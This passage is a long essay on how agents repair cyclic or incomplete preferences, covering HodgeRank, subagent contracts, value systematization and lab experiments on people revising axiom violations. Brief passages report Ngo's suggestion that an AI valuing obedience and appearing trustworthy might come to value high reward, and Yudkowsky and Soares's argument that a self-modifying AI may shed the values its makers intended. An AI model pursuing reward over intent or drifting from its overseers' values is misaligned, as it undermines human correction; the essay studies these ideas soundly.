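She also has to do more than reverse the preference. Suppose she stops preferring mushroom to onion and now prefers onion to mushroom by 1 cent. Her ranking has no cycle, but a seller can charge her 2 cents to go from mushroom to pineapple, charge her 3 cents to go from pineapple to onion, and then pay her 1 cent to go back to mushroom. She loses 4 cents. To prevent this while keeping her other two preferences as they are, she has to prefer onion to mushroom by 5 cents, a total change of 6 cents.

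### Adjusting every preference a little

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, propose a method that spreads the change over all the preferences. The method, which later became known as HodgeRank, gives each option i a score sᵢ. Let m(i, j) be the amount by which the agent prefers i to j, with a minus sign if it prefers j. The scores are the ones that minimise

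Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ − m(i, j))²,

where the sum runs over every pair the agent has compared. If it has compared all the pairs among n options and trusts each comparison equally, an option's score is the total of its margins over the others, divided by n:

sᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ m(i, j).

In the illustration, A scores (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B scores (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Under HodgeRank, the diner would therefore like onion best and be indifferent between pineapple and mushroom, whereas reversing her weakest preference would put pineapple above mushroom. The table compares the strengths of her preferences before and after each repair.

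| Preference | Before | After the cheapest reversal | After HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | −5 | −1 |

Consistent strengths add up to zero around a loop. Hers add up to 6 cents, so any repair has to remove a total of 6 cents. The cheapest reversal takes all 6 from C over A, while HodgeRank takes 2 from each of the three preferences. HodgeRank divides the change evenly because it minimises the sum of the squared changes, which is 12 for three changes of 2 and 36 for one change of 6.

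She could also minimise the total of the changes without squaring them. Jiang and colleagues consider this version because a few extreme comparisons affect it less. In the diner's case it gives no answer, because the total is the same whether she takes the 6 cents from any one of the three preferences or divides it among them in any proportion. Depending on how she divides it, she can reach any of the six rankings.

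With HodgeRank, she can measure how much of her original preferences the scores capture. The squares of the original strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the squares of the fitted strengths add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The remaining 12, about 86% of the total, comes from the cycle. Jiang and colleagues treat this remainder as a measure of how far to trust the ranking, and because it is so large here, the ranking deserves little trust.

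The method also lets the diner trust some comparisons more than others, which can change the result. Suppose she was sober when she chose mushroom over onion and drunk when she made the other two choices, so she gives the sober choice four times the weight. The best fit then takes only ⅔ of a cent from her preference for mushroom over onion, and 2⅔ cents from each of the others. Mushroom now ranks first, followed by onion and then pineapple, even though mushroom over onion was her weakest preference. She can't work out the weights from the cycle itself, so she has to rely on what she knows about how she made each choice.

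An option outside the cycle can also affect the scores. Suppose the restaurant adds anchovy, and she likes every other topping better: onion by 2, pineapple by 1 and mushroom by 3. The scores are now 1 for onion, 1/2 for mushroom, 0 for pineapple and −3/2 for anchovy. Mushroom and pineapple were tied, but mushroom now scores higher, even though she prefers pineapple when she compares them directly. The smallest reversal still changes only her preference for mushroom over onion, because anchovy isn't part of any cycle.

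HodgeRank is practical for an agent with a long list of options. It needs only ordinary arithmetic, on the order of a million steps for a hundred options, and it works even when the agent has compared only some of the pairs. It can also separate inconsistencies within groups of three options from those that appear only around longer loops. The longer loops matter when some comparisons are missing, because six options, for example, can then form a cycle that contains no inconsistent triple.

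This can help an agent decide how much of its ranking to keep unchanged. Jiang and colleagues imagine asking many gourmets to compare foods. The gourmets may not consistently rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them may prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. An agent with preferences like these could trust its ranking of the groups while doubting the order within each.

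Jiang and colleagues don't assume that cycles are errors, because one person can produce a cycle by judging options on several criteria, as Jay did when he weighed interesting work against pay. The scores don't show how much pay Jay should give up for interesting work, and he has to decide that before he can be sure which of his three comparisons to change.

### Fixes that leave the cycle in place

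Both methods use all the preferences together. An agent that repairs one conflict at a time may not get rid of the cycle. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples.

The entity prefers oranges to pears when it compares them directly. But it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it likes bananas exactly as much as oranges, which implies that pears are better than oranges. It notices this conflict and tries to fix it by valuing oranges and pears equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but the entity still has a cycle because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas.

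Grace describes the result as exactly as incoherent as before. That is true in the sense that no utility function fits either set of preferences, but a seller might now take less money from the entity. For instance, if the diner became indifferent between mushroom and onion, she would lose at most 5 cents a round instead of 6. Grace guesses that moves like the entity's are less common than ones that help, but says she doesn't know.

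A capable agent would surely spot the mistake with four fruits. It is easier to make when the agent can't see all its preferences at once. When the diner added olives to her list, she gained a second cycle: pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over olives, and olives over pineapple. (She also prefers onion to olives.) If she has noticed only the original cycle, each of the three repairs looks adequate, but they have different effects:

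- Reversing mushroom over onion leaves the second cycle as it was.
- Reversing onion over pineapple also leaves it and creates a new one: pineapple over onion, onion over olives, and olives over pineapple.
- Reversing pineapple over mushroom removes both cycles and creates no others.

With three toppings, she would have lost least by reversing her preference for mushroom over onion. With olives on the list, she would have to reverse another preference as well, and she may lose less by reversing her preference for pineapple over mushroom than by reversing both of those.

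### Keeping the behaviour and changing what it is about

An agent can also become coherent without changing any of its choices, by replacing its preferences about outcomes with preferences about which output to give for each input. The diner's preference for onion over pineapple would become a preference for taking onion when the menu offers onion and pineapple. She would likewise want to take pineapple when it offers pineapple and mushroom, and mushroom when it offers mushroom and onion. Everything she does would then maximise her utility.

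This repair is called conditionalization because each new preference applies only under a certain condition. The diner's utility function would resemble the one for the creature that lies twitching on the ground. But an observer invented the creature's function to describe what it was already doing, whereas the diner would adopt hers and stop caring which slice she ended up with.

She would also keep paying a seller to switch her from one pizza to the next around the menu. This is not a failure by her new preferences, but it would leave her less money for everything else. If she still cared about money, that preference would conflict with her rules about pizza. She could turn it into another set of rules, but then she would have to do the same for everything she wants money for. A person has so many connected preferences about outcomes that she would probably reject the result long before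 she finished.

Conditionalization is a much better fit for a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the opening of a story about a gambler, an ideal predictor would have him win or lose according to how likely each continuation was. Its preferences would already be about which outputs fit which inputs, not about whether he wins. If such a model acquired a small preference cycle about outcomes, the simplest repair might be to make those preferences conditional like the rest. Making it care consistently about outcomes could conflict with many of its existing preferences.

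An agent that repairs itself by conditionalizing its preference cycle becomes coherent but keeps losing resources, while an agent that reverses one of its preferences keeps them. If the two compete, the second will tend to end up with more control over their shared surroundings, even if neither had a reason of its own to choose one repair over the other.

### Contracts between parts of an agent

An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to give any up, but it does have to decide which new ones to add. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, which accepts a trade only if every member prefers it. They suggest that the subagents could settle which preferences to add by making a contract.

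In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. They give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They receive several chances to exchange their pizza for a randomly chosen one. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David refuses. As a result, they sometimes end up with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, which they both prefer.

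Before any offers arrive, John and David can agree that John won't veto a change from mushroom to anchovy and David won't veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. This gives them a complete joint ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But the agreement may be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a few months John would have to give way on 10 evenings and David on 20. David would gain 2 units each time John gives way and lose 1 each time he does so himself, so he would only break even and has no reason to sign. John would lose 10 units and gain 40. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to make the promises random. If David's promise has an even chance of applying on each occasion, he should expect to give way on only 10 evenings. On average, they then get anchovy as often as they would with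 no agreement and get pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings, which leaves each of them 10 units better off.

The same method would work for Kay, who can't rank a beach holiday of either length against the painting course. One part of her might want time with her children and another might want to paint. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences like hers strongly incomplete, because she prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. They argue that an agent like this can always fill the gaps in its preferences at random in a way that makes a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely. If no three options are related in this way, the agent can treat every gap as indifference, and a utility function will represent its preferences.

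They list several weaknesses in the argument. The subagents ignore the future when they accept or refuse a trade, but consider it when they sign the contract. If they looked ahead while trading, John and David might accept a mushroom pizza because they expected to exchange it for sausage, and its value to them would then change as time ran out. John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely. There might then be no single pair of probabilities that satisfied them both, though they could perhaps make up the difference with bets or insurance.

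Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that gaps in an agent's preferences don't force it into worse strategies. John and David lose out because each can veto any trade he doesn't like. If Kay is a single person who can't compare two holidays, she can accept some swaps without preferring what she gets. The contract is most useful to an agent that contains parts with different aims.

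It also leaves open which complete preferences the agent ends up with. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as a bargaining problem, and many contracts may benefit everyone. A contract might also settle little. Each topping comes first in one of the diner's three moods, second in another and last in the third, so there is no fair basis for choosing a favourite. A contract between her moods could still stop her paying for a swap once she has ordered, which would protect her money without giving her a ranking.

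### Absorbing particular values into a general one

Reversals, scores and contracts all rearrange an agent's preferences among a fixed set of options. An agent may instead find a broader value that explains why it cared about those options. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) defines the term as the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to Newton's mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity.

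The agent has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, keeping the values it already has. His clearest example of this trade-off is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. It replaces many separate moral intuitions with one value and gives answers where the intuitions conflict. But it requires people to accept conclusions they find repugnant, so it appeals mainly to those who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other changes are milder, as when a person comes to see her various worries about damage to nature as parts of being an environmentalist.

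Systematization can leave an old value with no influence. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Even a strong preference may be lost this way, because the new value now guides the choices that the old one did. A strong preference usually survives when the agent makes the smallest change that restores consistency, because reversing it would be a large change.

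The same starting value can develop into very different general values, depending on what other values the agent holds. Ngo suggests that an AI system that valued both obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that valued obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value getting high reward. Values can also become narrower. If an AI learns to acquire resources in general and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, it may come to care only about money.

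A commenter on *Value systematization* asks why an agent would systematize its values at all. The commenter argues that an agent that values X, Y and Z would still care about them after discovering that a simpler value W accounts for all three. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that the shortcut served its original values. On this view, people who move from particular values to general ones have merely forgotten why they adopted the general ones.

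Ngo replies that the original values may not be definite enough to keep. Someone might believe it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley onto one person to save others, but wrong to push a person onto the tracks for the same reason. She might also believe there is no moral difference between using a lever and using her hands. She can't follow all three beliefs, so there is no set of instructions for her to preserve. She can either keep her values as they are, which will leave many cases undecided, or simplify them, which will change some of them.

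This answers the objection only for values that conflict or have gaps. Even then, she could add an exception for each difficult case, which would make her values more complicated. Another commenter suggests this and compares it to how chess experts refine their rules with experience. She would have a reason to prefer the simpler system only if she already cared about simplicity. Ngo also accepts that his account is very speculative, especially for AI.

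Systematization probably wouldn't help the diner much. Ngo remarks that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food. The diner could decide that she has always wanted the freshest topping, which would give her a consistent ranking on any given evening. But unless freshness influenced her earlier choices, she would be replacing her tastes rather than explaining them.

### Repairing by one's present idea of a flaw

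Each of these procedures needs something that the cycle doesn't provide. Choosing the smallest reversal assumes that small reversals are best, HodgeRank needs weights, a contract needs a way to bargain, and systematization needs a balance between simplicity and conservatism. The agent has to get these from the rest of its current mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI able to change itself will correct whatever it currently regards as a flaw, and that if two of its drives conflict, it will use its other drives to settle the conflict (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the online resources to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). A person torn between spite and reconciliation may choose reconciliation as she grows wiser, but only because she already has feelings that favour it. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined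 may just become more dangerous.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives an example from evolution. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes. When people learn this, they don't conclude that their love for their children is a flawed version of a desire for more copies of their genes, or start spending all their time donating sperm and eggs. They judge their wants by what they already care about. Likewise, an AI could understand exactly what its makers intended and not want to become that.

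Some flaws look like flaws from almost any point of view. If an AI keeps making confident but wrong predictions about biology experiments, it will want to fix this, because accurate predictions help with nearly every goal. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, that goal gives it no reason to change the goal, because it will notice that keeping it leads to more enormous cheesecakes.

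A preference cycle resembles both examples. Losing money for nothing interferes with nearly every goal, so agents with very different values may agree to remove a costly cycle, but they may not agree on which preference to reverse. Three diners could share the illustration's cycle, know all the same facts, and still repair it differently. The first reverses her weakest preference and ranks onion, then pineapple, then mushroom. The second adjusts all three preferences equally and puts onion above the other two, which tie. The third gives extra weight to the choice she made sober and ranks mushroom, then onion, then pineapple. All three become consistent without making a mistake in reasoning.

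This makes it less likely that reflection will lead different agents to the same values simply by making them consistent. It is more plausible that agents who start out alike will end up alike. If two people share nearly all their values and each has one small cycle, repairing those cycles can't take them very far apart. But the range of possible results grows quickly with the number of conflicts. Ten separate cycles, each made up of three equally strong preferences, can be repaired in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways by reversing one preference in each.

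People sometimes seem to converge as they reflect. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that kinder resolutions may be more common among wiser people, and that people have come to care about the victims of slavery after starting with no concern for anyone outside their own group. They think this is a fact about humans, who share much of their emotional machinery, and not about minds in general. They also stress how much can depend on chance. Several people they know trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had at age five, six or seven, and doubt that they would have had the same thought on another day, or that it would have mattered as much.

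Grace agrees that reflection probably doesn't lead everyone to the same place, and says that even one person might reach different values depending on how her reflection went. But she is more hopeful about what follows, because if human values after reflection cover a region rather than a single point, an AI doesn't have to hit a precise target. An AI whose values differed slightly from yours might be no further from you than another version of yourself who had reflected under different circumstances.

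So both sides accept that the result depends on where an agent starts and how it proceeds, but they disagree about where AI systems will start. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's drives to be strange, including those about which drives to keep, so they think reflection would probably remove any traces of human values from training. For example, a curious AI that didn't value being curious might replace its curiosity with a calculation of how useful new information would be. Grace thinks that a system trained on a great deal of human behaviour might learn human values about as closely as image generators have learned human faces. If so, it might also learn to judge flaws roughly as humans do.

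In either case, the dependence on present drives makes a bad repair hard to undo. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an agent that keeps modifying itself will eventually stop wanting to change its basic preferences. The three diners may reach that point after a single repair. Each can find no cycle in her new preferences, nothing else she now considers a fault, and no reason to move towards the other two.

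## What people do when shown their own inconsistent choices

In 1952 Maurice Allais gave a version of his lottery choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose theory of rational choice included a form of Independence. Like many people, Savage made choices that violated the axiom. He then set the lotteries out ticket by ticket, saw what the two pairs had in common, and reversed one of his preferences. In his 1954 book he wrote that he had corrected an error.

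Savage had a theory to defend, so other people might not respond as he did. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people similar lotteries, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Many still violated Independence. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the experiment had only 29 participants and that no money depended on their choices.

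The economists Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the experiment with more people and real payments, and the violations again persisted. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) add in an earlier version of their paper that these participants violated Independence systematically only after reading the arguments. Some people who had obeyed the axiom must have been convinced by the case for violating it.

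### Rules that people choose for themselves

An argument from an experimenter may sway people simply because of who is making it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow and then showing them where their own choices broke those rules. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The rules included Transitivity, Independence and four others:

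- *Irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A from A and B.
- *Stochastic dominance*: if one lottery gives you at least as good a chance as another of beating any given amount, you choose it.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both doesn't change which one you choose.
- *Consistency*: if you choose A over B once, you always do.

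In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to have the rule determine their choice or to choose for themselves. Suppose someone accepted Transitivity and the experimenters later picked that decision for payment. She would choose between A and B, and then between B and C. If she took A and then B, she would get A rather than C without choosing between them. Accepting a rule she disagreed with could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want.

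Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom as a control. Under the opposite of Transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A. A participant who accepted every rule to please the experimenters, or to avoid making decisions, would accept the controls too. The experimenters also included six meaningless rules, which helped hide the pairing of axioms with their opposites.

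In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had violated the axioms. In the third stage, they saw each rule they had accepted beside any choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The experimenters paid each person for one decision picked at random from all three stages. The original choice could still be picked after a participant revised it, so people had a reason to take every stage seriously.

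About 85% of participants accepted each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow, and about 10% accepted each control rule. But accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. People who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

When participants saw the 468 violations of axioms they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and changed neither in 37%. In the remaining cases, they changed their choices and also dropped the axiom, or changed their choices in a way that still broke it. The table shows that the results varied a great deal between axioms. Its last column gives the share of violations that people repaired when they had accepted the opposite rule and broken it.

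| Axiom | Violations | Left alone | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% |

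When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time if the rule was an axiom, but 36% of the time if it was a control. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many axiom violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising from lotteries picked to produce violations.

Tiredness may explain why people left some violations alone. Participants left 31% alone the first time they could revise a violation of a given axiom and 40% the last time, though the difference could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Other participants may have wanted the axiom as a general rule but made an exception for the lotteries in front of them.

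One participant in a later online version said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow it. Someone who barely prefers one lottery to the other gives up little by following a rule. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit Independence (36%) than to drop it (17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Siding with an axiom is therefore not clear evidence that someone has thought harder about it.

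### Conflicts that people may not see

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these results one axiom at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The pooled figures give more weight to axioms with more questions and to people with more violations. Stochastic dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468 violations. After correcting for this weighting, Bayle and colleagues found that people repaired violations of an axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

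The data on two of the other four axioms are too limited to show much. People repaired 79% of their violations of Consistency, but so few accepted its opposite that there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare with. Branch independence has the same problem, and it passes the test under Nielsen and Rehbeck's original method. The results for Independence are more informative, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Those participants changed their choices to fit Independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite just as often.

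Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. On average, people repaired 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference is statistically clear, so the tendency to side with this axiom seems real. But in the original laboratory data, the corresponding rates were 71% and 17%, so how often people repair their choices depends heavily on the setting. Inattention may partly explain the difference, since 51% of the online participants accepted the opposite rule.

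Bayle and colleagues suggest that people repair some violations and not others because some axioms are too complex. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involved lotteries made by mixing other lotteries, and people are worse at working out what such mixtures are worth. Someone might sincerely want to follow Independence, read on the screen that her choices break it, and still not see why. If so, telling her about the conflict doesn't give her the full transparency that Worsnip's account of incoherence requires.

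This explanation fits every axiom but Consistency. Consistency is the simplest of the six rules, yet people did not repair violations of it significantly more often than violations of its opposite, though this may be because there was too little data. The particular lotteries may also matter more than the axioms. In two of the three sets of questions about Transitivity, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so people who violated the axiom had probably been careless and could easily see what to correct.

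Bayle and colleagues also say that people who violate Independence are probably rejecting it rather than failing to see the violation. The table offers limited support for this. A person who understood Independence and rejected it would have reason to drop it, yet participants dropped it in only 16% of cases and kept both the axiom and their choices in 47%. Slovic and Tversky's experiment is better evidence of rejection, because their participants had read an argument about the lotteries they were choosing between.

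### When a violation counts as intentional

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They tested Transitivity, Consistency, branch independence and stochastic dominance on 237 people in Bonn. They used the same three stages but left out the absurd control rules, which they suspected had made the axioms look better by comparison. Without those rules, the share of people who accepted each axiom ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for stochastic dominance.

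They also chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In one question, a random draw put participants in one of four columns, and each lottery paid a different amount in each:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so stochastic dominance requires people to choose the first. But someone who does so may find herself in the last column with nothing, knowing that she could have had €30. She might choose the second lottery to avoid that regret and not consider her choice a mistake.

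In the final stage, participants reviewed all their choices, including those that violated no axiom. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up wanting to follow the axiom and doing so, and as intentional if she ended up not wanting to follow it and still violating it. They left other combinations unclassified.

Fear of regret does not seem to explain why so many violations counted as intentional. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, so people could not see what the other lottery would have paid. Nobody violated stochastic dominance in this format. For the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of the violations the researchers could classify still counted as intentional.

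Herweg and colleagues' results depended much more on whose violations they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had accepted the axiom at the start, which excludes the people most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied that restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who accepted the axiom at the start |
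|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

In 2024 Herweg and colleagues wrote that their finding also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis. Their later figures are less favourable to the finding. Among people who had accepted the relevant axiom, most violations of stochastic dominance were mistakes. For the other three axioms, any difference between the number of violations that were mistakes and the number that were not could have been due to chance.

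Including everyone creates a different problem, because people may decline a rule they agree with. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to let it choose for her. If she then violates the rule and is too tired to revise anything, Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. If she had accepted the rule at the start and then behaved the same way, they would have left the violation unclassified. In about 71% of the violations they call intentional, the participant had not changed her mind about the rule since the first stage.

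The results for Consistency give another reason for doubt. In the plain lists, the researchers tested this axiom by asking the same question twice. About 27% of people gave different answers at least once, and 71% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues could classify were intentional. Few people can have objected on principle to giving the same answer twice. Some were probably indifferent between the lotteries, and others may have wanted to take each one once. People in either group have no conflict to repair, just as Kay's arbitrary choices between a holiday and a painting course would not show that she had changed her mind.

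The two groups' headline figures therefore measure different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who say they want to follow an axiom often do so when they revise their choices. Herweg and colleagues found that many people who violate an axiom never said they wanted to follow it and see no need to change. Humphrey and Kruse gave people reasons for the side they had not taken and found no general movement towards Independence. An agent that considers only whether it likes a rule in the abstract may reach a different conclusion from one that also considers why it might want to break the rule.

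### Repair without stating a rule

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell University students choose between imaginary retirement investments, and presented the same choice in several forms. For example, one form might show a gamble in two stages, and another might list only the final amounts and their probabilities. When a student's answers differed, the researchers put the two questions side by side and asked whether it made sense to answer them differently. If the student said no, she could change either answer. The researchers did not ask students to accept any general rule.

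They also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers just because someone questions them. The 237 students who took part in two sessions changed about 2% of the pairs that agreed, compared with 46% of the pairs that conflicted.

A similar experiment on a language model would need these extra questions even more, because a model may change any answer a user challenges. The researchers would have to collect its choices in separate conversations, then show it some pairs that conflicted and some that did not. If it revised both kinds equally often, it would be responding to the challenge rather than the conflict.

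When the students' choices formed a cycle, Benjamin and colleagues showed them the three to five options involved and asked them to rank the options or tick a box to refuse. The students ranked the options 73% of the time. In 46% of refusals, they said they did not know which option they preferred, which was the most common reason. In only 15% did they say the options seemed equally good. Some of the students who refused may have had incomplete preferences, but they may also have been unwilling to make the effort.

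Students showed 38% of the possible cycles at the start of the first session and 5% at the end of the second. The share of other possible conflicts fell from 22% to 8%. But the rate stayed at about 14% for one kind of conflict, in which some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. They may have thought that what they had given up was a good reason to choose differently.

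The fall in cycles is weak evidence that students moved toward stable preferences, because even a random ranking removes a cycle. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers from the two sessions, which were two to four weeks apart. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, 72.5% of answers matched across sessions before any revisions and 77.7% matched after them, so the revisions made answers slightly more stable.

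The students also became inconsistent again between sessions. They averaged 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end, and 0.8 when they came back. Most of them now faced different amounts of money, so they had not necessarily undone their earlier repairs, but those repairs did little to make their new choices consistent.

### Losing money to an experimenter

In the experiments described so far, people saw no loss from staying inconsistent. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tried the money pump on people who showed an inconsistency called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

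Suppose someone says that the risky bet is worth $6 to her and the safe one $4, yet prefers the safe bet when she chooses between them. An experimenter can sell her the risky bet for $6, let her exchange it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4. She has lost $2 through trades she made willingly, and the experimenter can repeat them.

Chu and Chu's participants learned to stop reversing their preferences after a few rounds of such trading. Byrnes expected the same of the woman who pays to swap sets of plates. A loss of this kind is much easier to notice than a violation of Independence, because people can see that they have less money.

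However, she can't tell from the loss whether to change her prices or her choice. She might also lower her price for the risky bet just to stop the experimenter from exploiting her, even though she likes the bet as much as before.

### Consistent answers around an arbitrary number

People can also give consistent answers that depend on something irrelevant. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed students several products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked the students for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more than students with low ones.

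Yet nearly all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The number affected how much they offered overall, but their offers for related products stayed in a sensible order. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness.

A student who reviewed her own offers would find nothing to repair, because they contain no cycle and nobody could run a money pump on her if she always paid what she had offered. To discover how arbitrary the offers were, she would have to learn what she would have offered with a different number, but she can't answer for the first time again. The pizza diner could have the same difficulty after breaking her cycle, if she ranked onion highest only because she thought of it first.

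## Making the change last

An agent that has chosen which preference to give up still has to stick to its decision. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment were inconsistent again when they returned a few weeks later. If the pizza diner decides to rank onion above mushroom, she still likes mushroom and may act on that next Friday.

Someone who can't change a preference can still limit her ability to act on it. The diner could tell the waiter when she arrives to ignore any later request to change her order. To choose a restriction that works, though, she has to predict what she will want later and how strongly.

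### Predicting a later self

Economists have mostly studied this kind of prediction in people with time-inconsistent preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, describe the formula that most of them use:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is what the person enjoys or suffers now, u₁ is what she will enjoy or suffer one period later, and so on. The factor δ is the standard discount for each period of delay, while β applies equally to all future periods. Her preferences are time-consistent if β is 1, and she has present bias if it is less than 1.

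Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 is choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values them at 8 and 15, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it prefers the 16. The agent with the discount 1/(1 + t) changed its mind in the same way, but under this formula a preference can reverse only when one of the rewards becomes immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is closer to human psychology, though they acknowledge that few studies have compared the two formulas directly.

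An agent can detect signs of present bias in its behaviour before its preferences reverse. Suppose it cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If it applied the same discount to every day, it would care only 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026 times as much about a year from now as about today. Hardly anyone is that impatient about the distant future, so even slight impatience over a single day suggests present bias (β < 1).

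What the agent does about its bias depends on what it believes its β will be later, which economists write as β̂. A naive agent has β̂ = 1, so it expects to have no present bias later. A sophisticated agent knows its true β. A partly naive agent expects some bias but underestimates it, so its β̂ lies between β and 1.

Sophistication can do harm. Suppose a woman with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 owns a bottle of wine that would give her 4 units of pleasure today, 7 tomorrow, 12 on the third day and 20 on the fourth, after which it will spoil. She also has a chore to finish within the same four days. The effort it takes rises on the same schedule, from 4 units today to 7, 12 and then 20, and its benefits are the same whenever she does it.

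| | Pleasure from the wine | Cost of the chore |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 20 (day 4) | 4 (day 1) |
| Naive | 12 (day 3) | 20 (day 4) |
| Sophisticated | 4 (day 1) | 7 (day 2) |

If she is naive, she waits until the third day and then drinks the wine, because she prefers 12 units now to 20 tomorrow, which count as only 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would drink it on the third day. On the second day, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 12, or 6, so she would drink the wine then for 7. On the first day, waiting is worth only half of 7, or 3.5, so she drinks it at once for 4.

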